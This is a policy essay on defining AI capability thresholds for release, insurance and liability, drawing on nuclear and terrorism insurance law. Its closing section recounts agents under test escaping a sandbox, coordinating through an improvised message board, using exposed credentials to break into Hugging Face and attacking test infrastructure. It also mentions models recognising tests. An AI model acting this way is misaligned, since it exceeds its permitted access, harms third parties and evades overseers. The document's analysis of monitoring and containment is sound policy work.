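More than 2,000 people sued because they believed that radiation had made them ill. Their cases were harder because, without the finding, they had to show that the operators had broken a duty of care. The operators had admitted that radiation at the plant's boundary exceeded one of the federal limits. In 1995, 16 years after the accident, the Third Circuit held that those limits set the standard of care and that the operators had violated it, as summarised in ELR's *In re TMI* (1995).

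Safety limits thus decided one part of a liability case. The court relied on them because they represented regulators' considered judgement about how much radiation the public could be exposed to. A capability threshold that an AI company sets for itself doesn't have that authority, but one set by a regulator might if it described how much risk the company could impose on the public.

The residents still lost. The Third Circuit later upheld judgment against the first group because they could not establish the basic elements of their claims. The Associated Press' *For Three Mile Island plaintiffs, legal action is over, lawyers say* reported in December 2002 that the litigation had ended for 1,990 people. With a finding of an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, the residents would not have had to argue over negligence, but they would still have had to prove that radiation caused their illnesses.

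The finding might have mattered more to 42 other plaintiffs who missed Pennsylvania's two-year deadline and sued in Mississippi, which allowed six years (Third Circuit, 1996). The court applied Pennsylvania's deadline and barred their claims, according to ELR's *In re TMI* (1996). The finding would have given them more time to sue, though perhaps not enough to save their claims.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had doubts about its test after Three Mile Island. In 1985 it proposed three replacements, two of which would have lowered the whole-body dose threshold from 20 rem to 5, partly to match the government's guidelines for emergency measures such as evacuation. It abandoned all three in *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000). It reasoned that the guidelines were meant for deciding when to protect people and had no bearing on when companies should lose their defences.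 A utility official had also warned that a lower threshold would raise premiums and might eventually make insurance hard to get.

The campaign group Public Citizen had asked for a change in 1979, and criticised the refusal in *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000). A law review article, *Abolishing the “Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence” Threshold of the Price-Anderson Act*, argued for removing the threshold altogether. The commission's reasoning is a good argument against copying a number from one purpose to another, but a weaker defence of the numbers chosen in 1968, because they left the country's worst reactor accident far below the threshold.

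### Certified acts of terrorism

Insurers largely stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trout and colleagues describe how this halted construction and grounded aviation, and fear something similar after an AI disaster. They estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew.

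Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses that buy most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance, and the federal government shares the largest losses. Before the government pays, the Treasury Secretary must certify the attack as an act of terrorism, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The attack must be violent or dangerous, generally cause damage in the United States, and be part of an effort to coerce the public or the government.

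The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act sets separate loss levels for certification and for federal payment. In 2015, Congress scheduled yearly increases in the payment level, which reached $200 million in 2020. The 2019 renewal kept that level and extended the scheme to the end of 2027.

| Insured losses from the attack | Can the Treasury certify it? | Does the government share the cost? |
|---|---|---|
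| $4 million | No, because losses must exceed $5 million | No |
| $100 million | Yes | No, unless certified losses that year exceed $200 million |
| $5 billion | Yes | Yes, once an insurer's losses exceed its deductible |

Each insurer's deductible is 20% of its previous year's premiums for the kinds of insurance the scheme covers. The government pays 80% of the rest, up to an overall cap of $100 billion. Suppose an insurer with $2 billion in premiums owes $1 billion after an attack. It bears the first $400 million, and the government pays $480 million of the remaining $600 million.

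In the Act's first 20 years, the Treasury didn't certify a single attack, including the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. Businesses therefore have little basis for predicting its decisions. A company whose policy covers only certified acts could find that an obvious terrorist attack isn't covered. A company that turned down terrorism cover and accepted an exclusion for certified acts would be better off without certification, because its ordinary property policy might then pay. Neither company can challenge the Treasury's decision in court. In 2015 Congress, concerned about delays, ordered a study of how long certification should take.

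Certification also moves lawsuits over the attack into federal court, although state law still largely determines who must pay. A separate 2002 law, the SAFETY Act, limits the liability of companies that sell approved anti-terrorism technology. Under that law, the Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether an act of terrorism has happened, using a definition with no $5 million minimum. Two officials could therefore classify the same attack differently.

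The Treasury's decision depends much more on the attackers' motive and the amount of damage than on their weapon. If a group used an AI model to shut down a power grid to coerce the government, the attack might qualify. The same attack probably would not qualify if a gang carried it out for a ransom.

### Trout's Critical AI Occurrences

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes adapting the nuclear scheme to AI. Developers of the most advanced models would be liable for harm to outsiders from "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. They would also have to insure against that liability.

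The liability would be strict, so a developer could not escape it by showing that it had been careful. It would also be exclusive, so only the developer would be liable, which reduces litigation and stops insurers from facing claims against several companies over one event. The liability would be capped well above what the developer could pay from its own resources. Trout thinks raising the cap much beyond $200 billion would make companies do less AI work without making them more careful.

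He argues for compulsory insurance partly because the companies that push ahead fastest in a new industry may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. A premium makes them pay something for that danger now, instead of leaving it as a cost they hope never to face.

Trout also expects insurers to improve safety, as he believes they have in nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the first layer of cover, sends specialised engineers to inspect plants. When a utility ignored warnings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, the institute took them to the utility's board and the regulator, which led to the dismissal of two senior executives. Both organisations use their own judgement about a plant, in addition to the safety rules that every plant must meet.

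Trout differs from the nuclear rules mainly by including near misses. Three Mile Island seriously damaged a reactor but released little radiation, so it might well count as an event that easily could have caused a catastrophe. Including near misses would let the law respond before a disaster happens, as Weil's punitive damages would. If an AI agent came close to disabling a power grid but only damaged one substation, the substation's owner could claim compensation without proving that the developer had been careless.

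But someone would have to decide what "easily" means. The argument over the hypothetical child at Three Mile Island was about one dose, which the commission could compare with a table of limits. There is no such table for how close an AI agent came to disabling a grid, and a developer facing strict liability would have a strong incentive to argue that it had not come close.

Trout suggests several possible criteria for these events, including the amount of money lost, the technical failure involved, the type of threat and whether critical infrastructure was affected. Capability levels aren't among them, but they could still help determine which developers have to buy the insurance, much as generating capacity determines which reactors join the second layer.

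### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The second layer of nuclear insurance works because 95 reactors share the cost. If five AI developers had to raise the same $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion, and with a limit of $200 billion, each would owe $40 billion. Even the nuclear scheme might not cover the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service puts the damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than $90 billion, and calculates that a similar accident at three American reactors would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion. Critics call the limit a subsidy, because owners don't pay for insurance against the full cost of a disaster. Supporters reply that victims get a reliable source of compensation.

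A reactor also stays in one place, where inspectors can visit it and instruments can measure radiation at the fence. An AI model can run in many data centres at once, and anyone can copy it if the developer publishes its parameters. No single measurement shows how much harm it has caused. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) therefore predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident for insurance purposes.

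Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear weapons are a poor comparison for AI because they involve central control, physical constraints and distinct catastrophic events. They say their own comparison with civilian nuclear power avoids these objections, but it does so only partly. Civilian reactors have private owners, as AI models do, but they are still large physical objects, and a serious accident at one is easy to recognize.

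Nuclear law and Trout's proposal also hold different companies responsible. The Price-Anderson Act holds the plant's owner responsible for an accident, even if the reactor's manufacturer contributed to it. Trout would hold the developer of the AI model responsible instead of the business that uses it. He argues that developers know more about the models than users do, and that users can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. That makes sense for an agent that escapes everyone's control, but less sense if a utility carelessly connects an agent to its control room against the developer's advice.

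Misuse is also harder to handle for AI than for nuclear power. Price-Anderson covers incidents caused by theft and sabotage, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If saboteurs damage a reactor, the harmful material still comes from the plant. But when somebody uses a model's advice to make a weapon, victims have to show that the advice made a difference, even under strict liability. The residents near Three Mile Island could not prove their case despite years of work on radiation measurements.

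## The case for a common definition and the possible compromises

Nuclear regulators, insurers and courts can work with separate definitions partly because anyone with the right instruments can measure radiation. Dangerous capabilities in AI are much harder to measure, and few organisations can do it. That gives some force to the argument that developers, insurers and courts should share one definition, which runs as follows:

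1. Expert evaluations of dangerous capabilities are expensive, and few people can carry them out.
2. Shared terms make results comparable between developers, insurance policies and court cases.
3. Insurers can cover a risk more easily if they can predict what the law will make their customers pay.
4. If every institution has its own definition, a developer can pick the most convenient one for each purpose.

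Therefore, release, insurance and liability decisions should all use the same definition.

Each premise has supporters among insurers, auditors or governments, but most of them want less than the conclusion calls for. Trout and colleagues, for example, recommend common standards and consistent policy wording, but not a single capability level to settle all three decisions.

### Premises, objections and replies

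The premise about cost is the easiest to defend. Brundage and colleagues want auditors with expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and expect that some organisations will have to form consortia because they lack some of this expertise. Computing adds to the cost. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 graphics processors searching for universal jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many requests. No insurer could repeat that for every customer, and Trout and colleagues advise insurers to speed up their work by using audit reports that customers already have.

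The obvious objection to a common definition is that institutions can share test results and still apply their own cut-offs. Supporters can reply that somebody has to choose the tests, and that the few available testers will mostly test for whatever the official definition covers. If it covers only attacks on well-defended software, an insurer that wants to know whether agents stay inside their test environments may find that nobody has checked. This is a good reason to agree on abilities and tests, but not a reason for an insurer and a court to change their decisions at the same score.

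To improve comparability, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers build a shared database of AI incidents, classified in a standard way, and that trade bodies publish model wording for AI definitions and exclusions. They want to avoid the costly ambiguity that troubled cyber insurance.

An early agreement on a definition may preserve early mistakes. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of advanced AI, because the technology changes so quickly. Ball points out that many thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared would not have covered them, because much of their ability came from a later stage of training, even though they were plainly among the most advanced models. He adds that developers now update their models almost weekly.

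But Ziosi and colleagues also warn that uncoordinated efforts may duplicate work and leave people unsure which rules apply where. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that include a margin of safety. They call capability an imperfect proxy for risk but would not wait for a better one. A common definition could carry a version number and an expiry date, but results would be comparable only if everyone also used the same tests.

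The premise about predictable law comes mainly from insurers. Trout and colleagues ask governments to reduce legal uncertainty and to recognise effective private standards in official guidance. They think insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry works together.

However, an insurer mostly needs to predict who will pay and how much, and a law can settle both without mentioning capability. Nuclear law does so by making the plant's owner responsible and fixing the amount of cover. A common threshold could also make AI insurance less stable. Three companies supply most of the models that businesses build on. If every policy excluded models above the same threshold, classifying a single model as above it could remove cover from thousands of businesses on the same day, the kind of sudden withdrawal Trout and colleagues fear. Insurers could avoid this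 with notice periods or gradual price changes, but then they would share only the definition and still decide for themselves how it affects cover and prices.

The last premise is about companies choosing whichever definition suits them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. According to Raman and colleagues, each company could base its thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. Under the commitments, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union announced that they also intended to define thresholds.

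Under the Seoul commitments, each company that signed must set a threshold but can choose what kind. A developer could stress its model's modest test scores when it decides on release, its strong safeguards when it buys insurance, and its low estimate of risk when somebody sues. All three statements could be true, and each could omit the most unfavorable evidence.

The best counterargument comes from Ball, who wants the private certifiers he proposes to compete with different approaches because nobody yet knows which one works. A single definition would also give companies a single target for lobbying. Supporters of a common definition can reply that competition among certifiers only helps if customers want strict ones. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that companies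 could exceed, which would leave room for experiments. The worry about convenient definitions is therefore a strong reason to have something in common, but a shared minimum seems enough to address it.

### The reward for not finding out

A common definition also changes how much a developer has to lose from a test. Suppose another round of testing costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of showing that a model exceeds the threshold. If it does, safeguards would cost $10 million and save the developer $20 million in losses of its own. The test is worth running, because a 30% chance of a net saving of $10 million is worth $3 million, more than the test costs.

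Suppose the same finding adds $15 million to the developer's insurance premium. Counting the cost of the test, a positive result then leaves the developer $7 million worse off than not testing, so a company that considered only its own money would skip the test. If the finding also made the developer liable for more of the harm, it would have even less reason to test.

An insurer could reverse this by charging the extra $15 million for any model that had not been through the test. Testing would then give the developer a 70% chance of avoiding the charge, an expected saving of $10.5 million. But the developer would also benefit from a test too crude to find anything, so someone other than the developer would have to choose the test.

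Precautionary designations are especially easy for a company to avoid, because outsiders can rarely show that it should have made one. The company can interpret an ambiguous result in its own favor without lying.

Companies in other industries have manipulated tests when sales depended on the results. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel vehicles contained software that could recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution during it. Regulators had a common limit and a common test, and the company designed its cars around the test. This was deliberate fraud, which is very different from stopping an evaluation early, but developers have much more discretion over AI evaluations than carmakers had over emissions tests.

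There is little direct evidence from AI, and it is mixed. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed that a precautionary label can expose a company to legal complaints it would otherwise have avoided. But when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it announced this within about a day, even though this meant pausing some of its own work. The announcement did not automatically raise OpenAI's premiums or decide any lawsuit, so it is weak evidence of how a company would behave if an announcement had those effects.

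Supporters of a common definition answer that independent auditors can do the testing. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has selected. They also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and they urge research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

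These measures would help, but they are not yet reliable enough to justify very heavy consequences. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest is the best of current practice, and only the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible. A legislature that tied release, insurance and liability to one finding today would be relying on auditors whom a determined company could still mislead.

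The other part of the answer is to protect companies that disclose problems. Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymised incident database at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on NASA's reporting system for aviation safety, alongside compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. There are so few leading developers, however, that readers could often guess who had filed an anonymous report. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing. They would keep these narrow so that victims of harm do not lose their claims.

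A similarly narrow rule might protect precautionary designations by making a company's decision to treat a model as dangerous inadmissible as proof that the model was dangerous. Victims could still use the test results behind the decision. American evidence law already does something like this for repairs. An injured person generally cannot use a company's later safety improvements to prove that it was negligent, because companies might otherwise put off making them.

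### Four ways to share

The choice is wider than one definition or three. The table compares four designs and suggests a plausible way to run each one.

| Design | What the institutions share | Who sets it | Who tests | How often it changes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line for everything | Abilities, tests, cut-off and the moment when consequences begin | A legislature or regulator | Licensed auditors | Every year or two | One mistake distorts all three decisions, and developers avoid adverse findings |
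| Graded levels with separate consequences | Abilities, tests and the boundaries between levels | A standards body, with government approval | Developers, with auditors checking | Yearly, and after serious incidents | People treat the level as a measure of total risk |
| Shared evidence with separate cut-offs | Abilities, tests and detailed results | A standards body for the tests; each institution for its cut-off | Independent testers with secure access | Tests with each major model; cut-offs as needed | The evidence has gaps, or insurers and courts misread it |
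| Separate criteria | Nothing | Each institution | Each institution's own experts | Whenever each one chooses | Duplicate tests, conflicting answers and convenient definitions |

A single threshold for release, insurance and liability is the simplest design to explain, but it is the slowest to correct because each revision would change people's legal rights. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months; at that rate, it grows eightfold in a year. A threshold that was sensible when a legislature adopted it could soon apply to nearly every new model, including those of smaller companies that Ball thinks might be unable to comply.

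Graded levels would be less abrupt. If a model reached OpenAI's High level, for instance, its developer might have to restrict access and an insurer might review how many of its customers were exposed, but nobody's liability would automatically change. Models at the same level could still differ in ways the level didn't show. The standards body could resemble the non-profit "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose, which would need final government approval for its standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

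Sharing the evidence has a good precedent in the electrical industry, where, according to Trout and colleagues, insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. AI evidence is harder to keep up to date. An audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. They would also give full reports to company boards and sometimes regulators, and shorter versions to others. An insurer with only the shorter version might lack the details it needs to set its own cut-off.

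Separate criteria would let each institution ask exactly what it needs to know, but they would require the most testing. Insurers and victims would often still have to rely on the developer's tests because they could not afford their own.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The four designs would have led to different results in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to have no internet access.

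According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to their tasks, found login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed, and broke into its production systems between 11 and 13 July. They coordinated through a message board they improvised, first from files and later from folder names.

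GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls Internal Model 1 were the two models involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Internal Model 1 did most of the damage. It was about the same scale as Sol, and OpenAI never meant to release it. Astra took no part. In a separate incident on 19 July, agents using another internal model, one from the Astra family, gained control of some of OpenAI's own systems.

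OpenAI had rated Sol High in cybersecurity. It published Sol's system card on 9 July, two days before the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. In the card, OpenAI explained that Sol could find flaws and build parts of attacks but had not managed to complete an attack on a well-defended target by itself. OpenAI's account of 26 August gives no level for Internal Model 1, though OpenAI (2026) had described it in July as even more capable than Sol. OpenAI cannot have designated it Critical at the time, because in September it named Astra as the first Critical model.

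The breach doesn't prove that Sol's level was wrong. Agents using Sol mostly repeated an attack that others had discovered, and they copied some private data. Hugging Face also may not have been as well defended as the targets in OpenAI's tests. But the agents were much more effective together than any one would have been alone, so a level assigned to one model may understate what hundreds of agents can do when they share discoveries. In a post explaining why Sol fell below Critical, OpenAI cautioned that benchmark thresholds cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

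The known losses are serious but far from catastrophic. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI later found that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and used accounts on four other services.

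Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing. In July, The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither. The $100 million is a demand rather than a measured loss, and even that amount is only a tenth of the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI had losses too, as it delayed training and rebuilt systems. Fortune reported in August that the affair was costing the company millions.

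### What each design would have changed

The harm came before any release, and Internal Model 1 was never going to be released. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards during development only for Critical models. The agents were also taking one of the tests that a company uses to determine a model's level, and a rule that applies only after the result is known cannot make the test itself safe.

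| Design | What the developer would have known or had to do | What an insurer would have known | What a court would have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line, set at Critical | No added duty during testing | No reason to change cover or price | A finding in the developer's favour, whatever the warning signs |
| Graded levels | A duty to monitor tests of Sol, if the High level carried one | That Sol was powerful, but little about containment | Evidence that hacking by the model was foreseeable |
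| Shared evidence | Test scores alongside records of earlier escapes | That containment had already failed, if the records included incidents | A dated record of what the developer knew |
| Separate criteria | Much the same as in July | Whatever its own questions about test environments brought out | Evidence obtained from the developer after a claim |

A line at Critical would have done the most harm if falling below it protected the developer from claims. A line at High would have covered Sol, but it would have covered Internal Model 1 only if OpenAI had to classify research models too. Brundage and colleagues had recommended in January that audits include models a company uses only internally, because these can cause harm without being released. Ball makes a related proposal to regulate the company instead of the model, which would cover everything the company develops.

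A court would probably care less about the level than about the warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put them in its headline, and OpenAI's report sets them out:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that they did not need to stop it.
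- On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline and closed the known routes, and cyber evaluations resumed two days later.

OpenAI accepts that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. It also found that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs this way, so a claimant could argue that extending the practice to dangerous tests was an obvious precaution.

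OpenAI would have a reasonable defence, because it had tested the sandbox and the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody knew about. Security experts have been unsympathetic. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* quotes Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits, who called the escape a containment failure, but the article also notes that such judgements benefit from hindsight. Hugging Face would also have to show that the law compensates its kind of loss, since nobody was hurt and the loss was probably mostly financial. None of these arguments depends on whether Sol was High or Critical.

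Insurers would face a different question, whether a policy covers an attack that no person ordered. According to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, standard cyber policies commonly pay when criminals use AI to attack a customer, but typically exclude or do not address harm that a customer's own AI does to somebody else. With only a standard policy, OpenAI could be uninsured for a claim by Hugging Face. Hugging Face's insurer might also object to paying, because the usual cover assumes that a human attacker is directing the AI. Mondaq advises businesses to ask whether their insurers will require evidence of controls that contain AI. Such evidence would be more useful for pricing this risk than a capability level.

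Shared evidence would have helped all three parties most, provided it included incidents and behaviour as well as ability. The system card contained one relevant warning, that Sol was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what users wanted in coding tasks, although it rarely did so.

After the breach, OpenAI tested this tendency more directly. It gave the models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the infrastructure in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

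Astra has the higher capability level, so an insurer that priced by level would have charged more for Astra than for Sol. The test suggests that Sol is the riskier of the two for this type of accident. That result should be treated with caution, because OpenAI ran the test itself and models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Astra would also be more dangerous if it did attack something, or if criminals got hold of it. But the comparison shows how even a correctly assigned capability level can mislead an insurer about accidents.

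OpenAI has since adopted a rule close to the graded design. It now monitors the reasoning of every model at least as capable as Sol whenever the model uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. The rule applies before anyone plans a release and does not require a formal designation. Before the first dangerous test begins, someone at OpenAI still has to judge whether a new research model is as capable as Sol.
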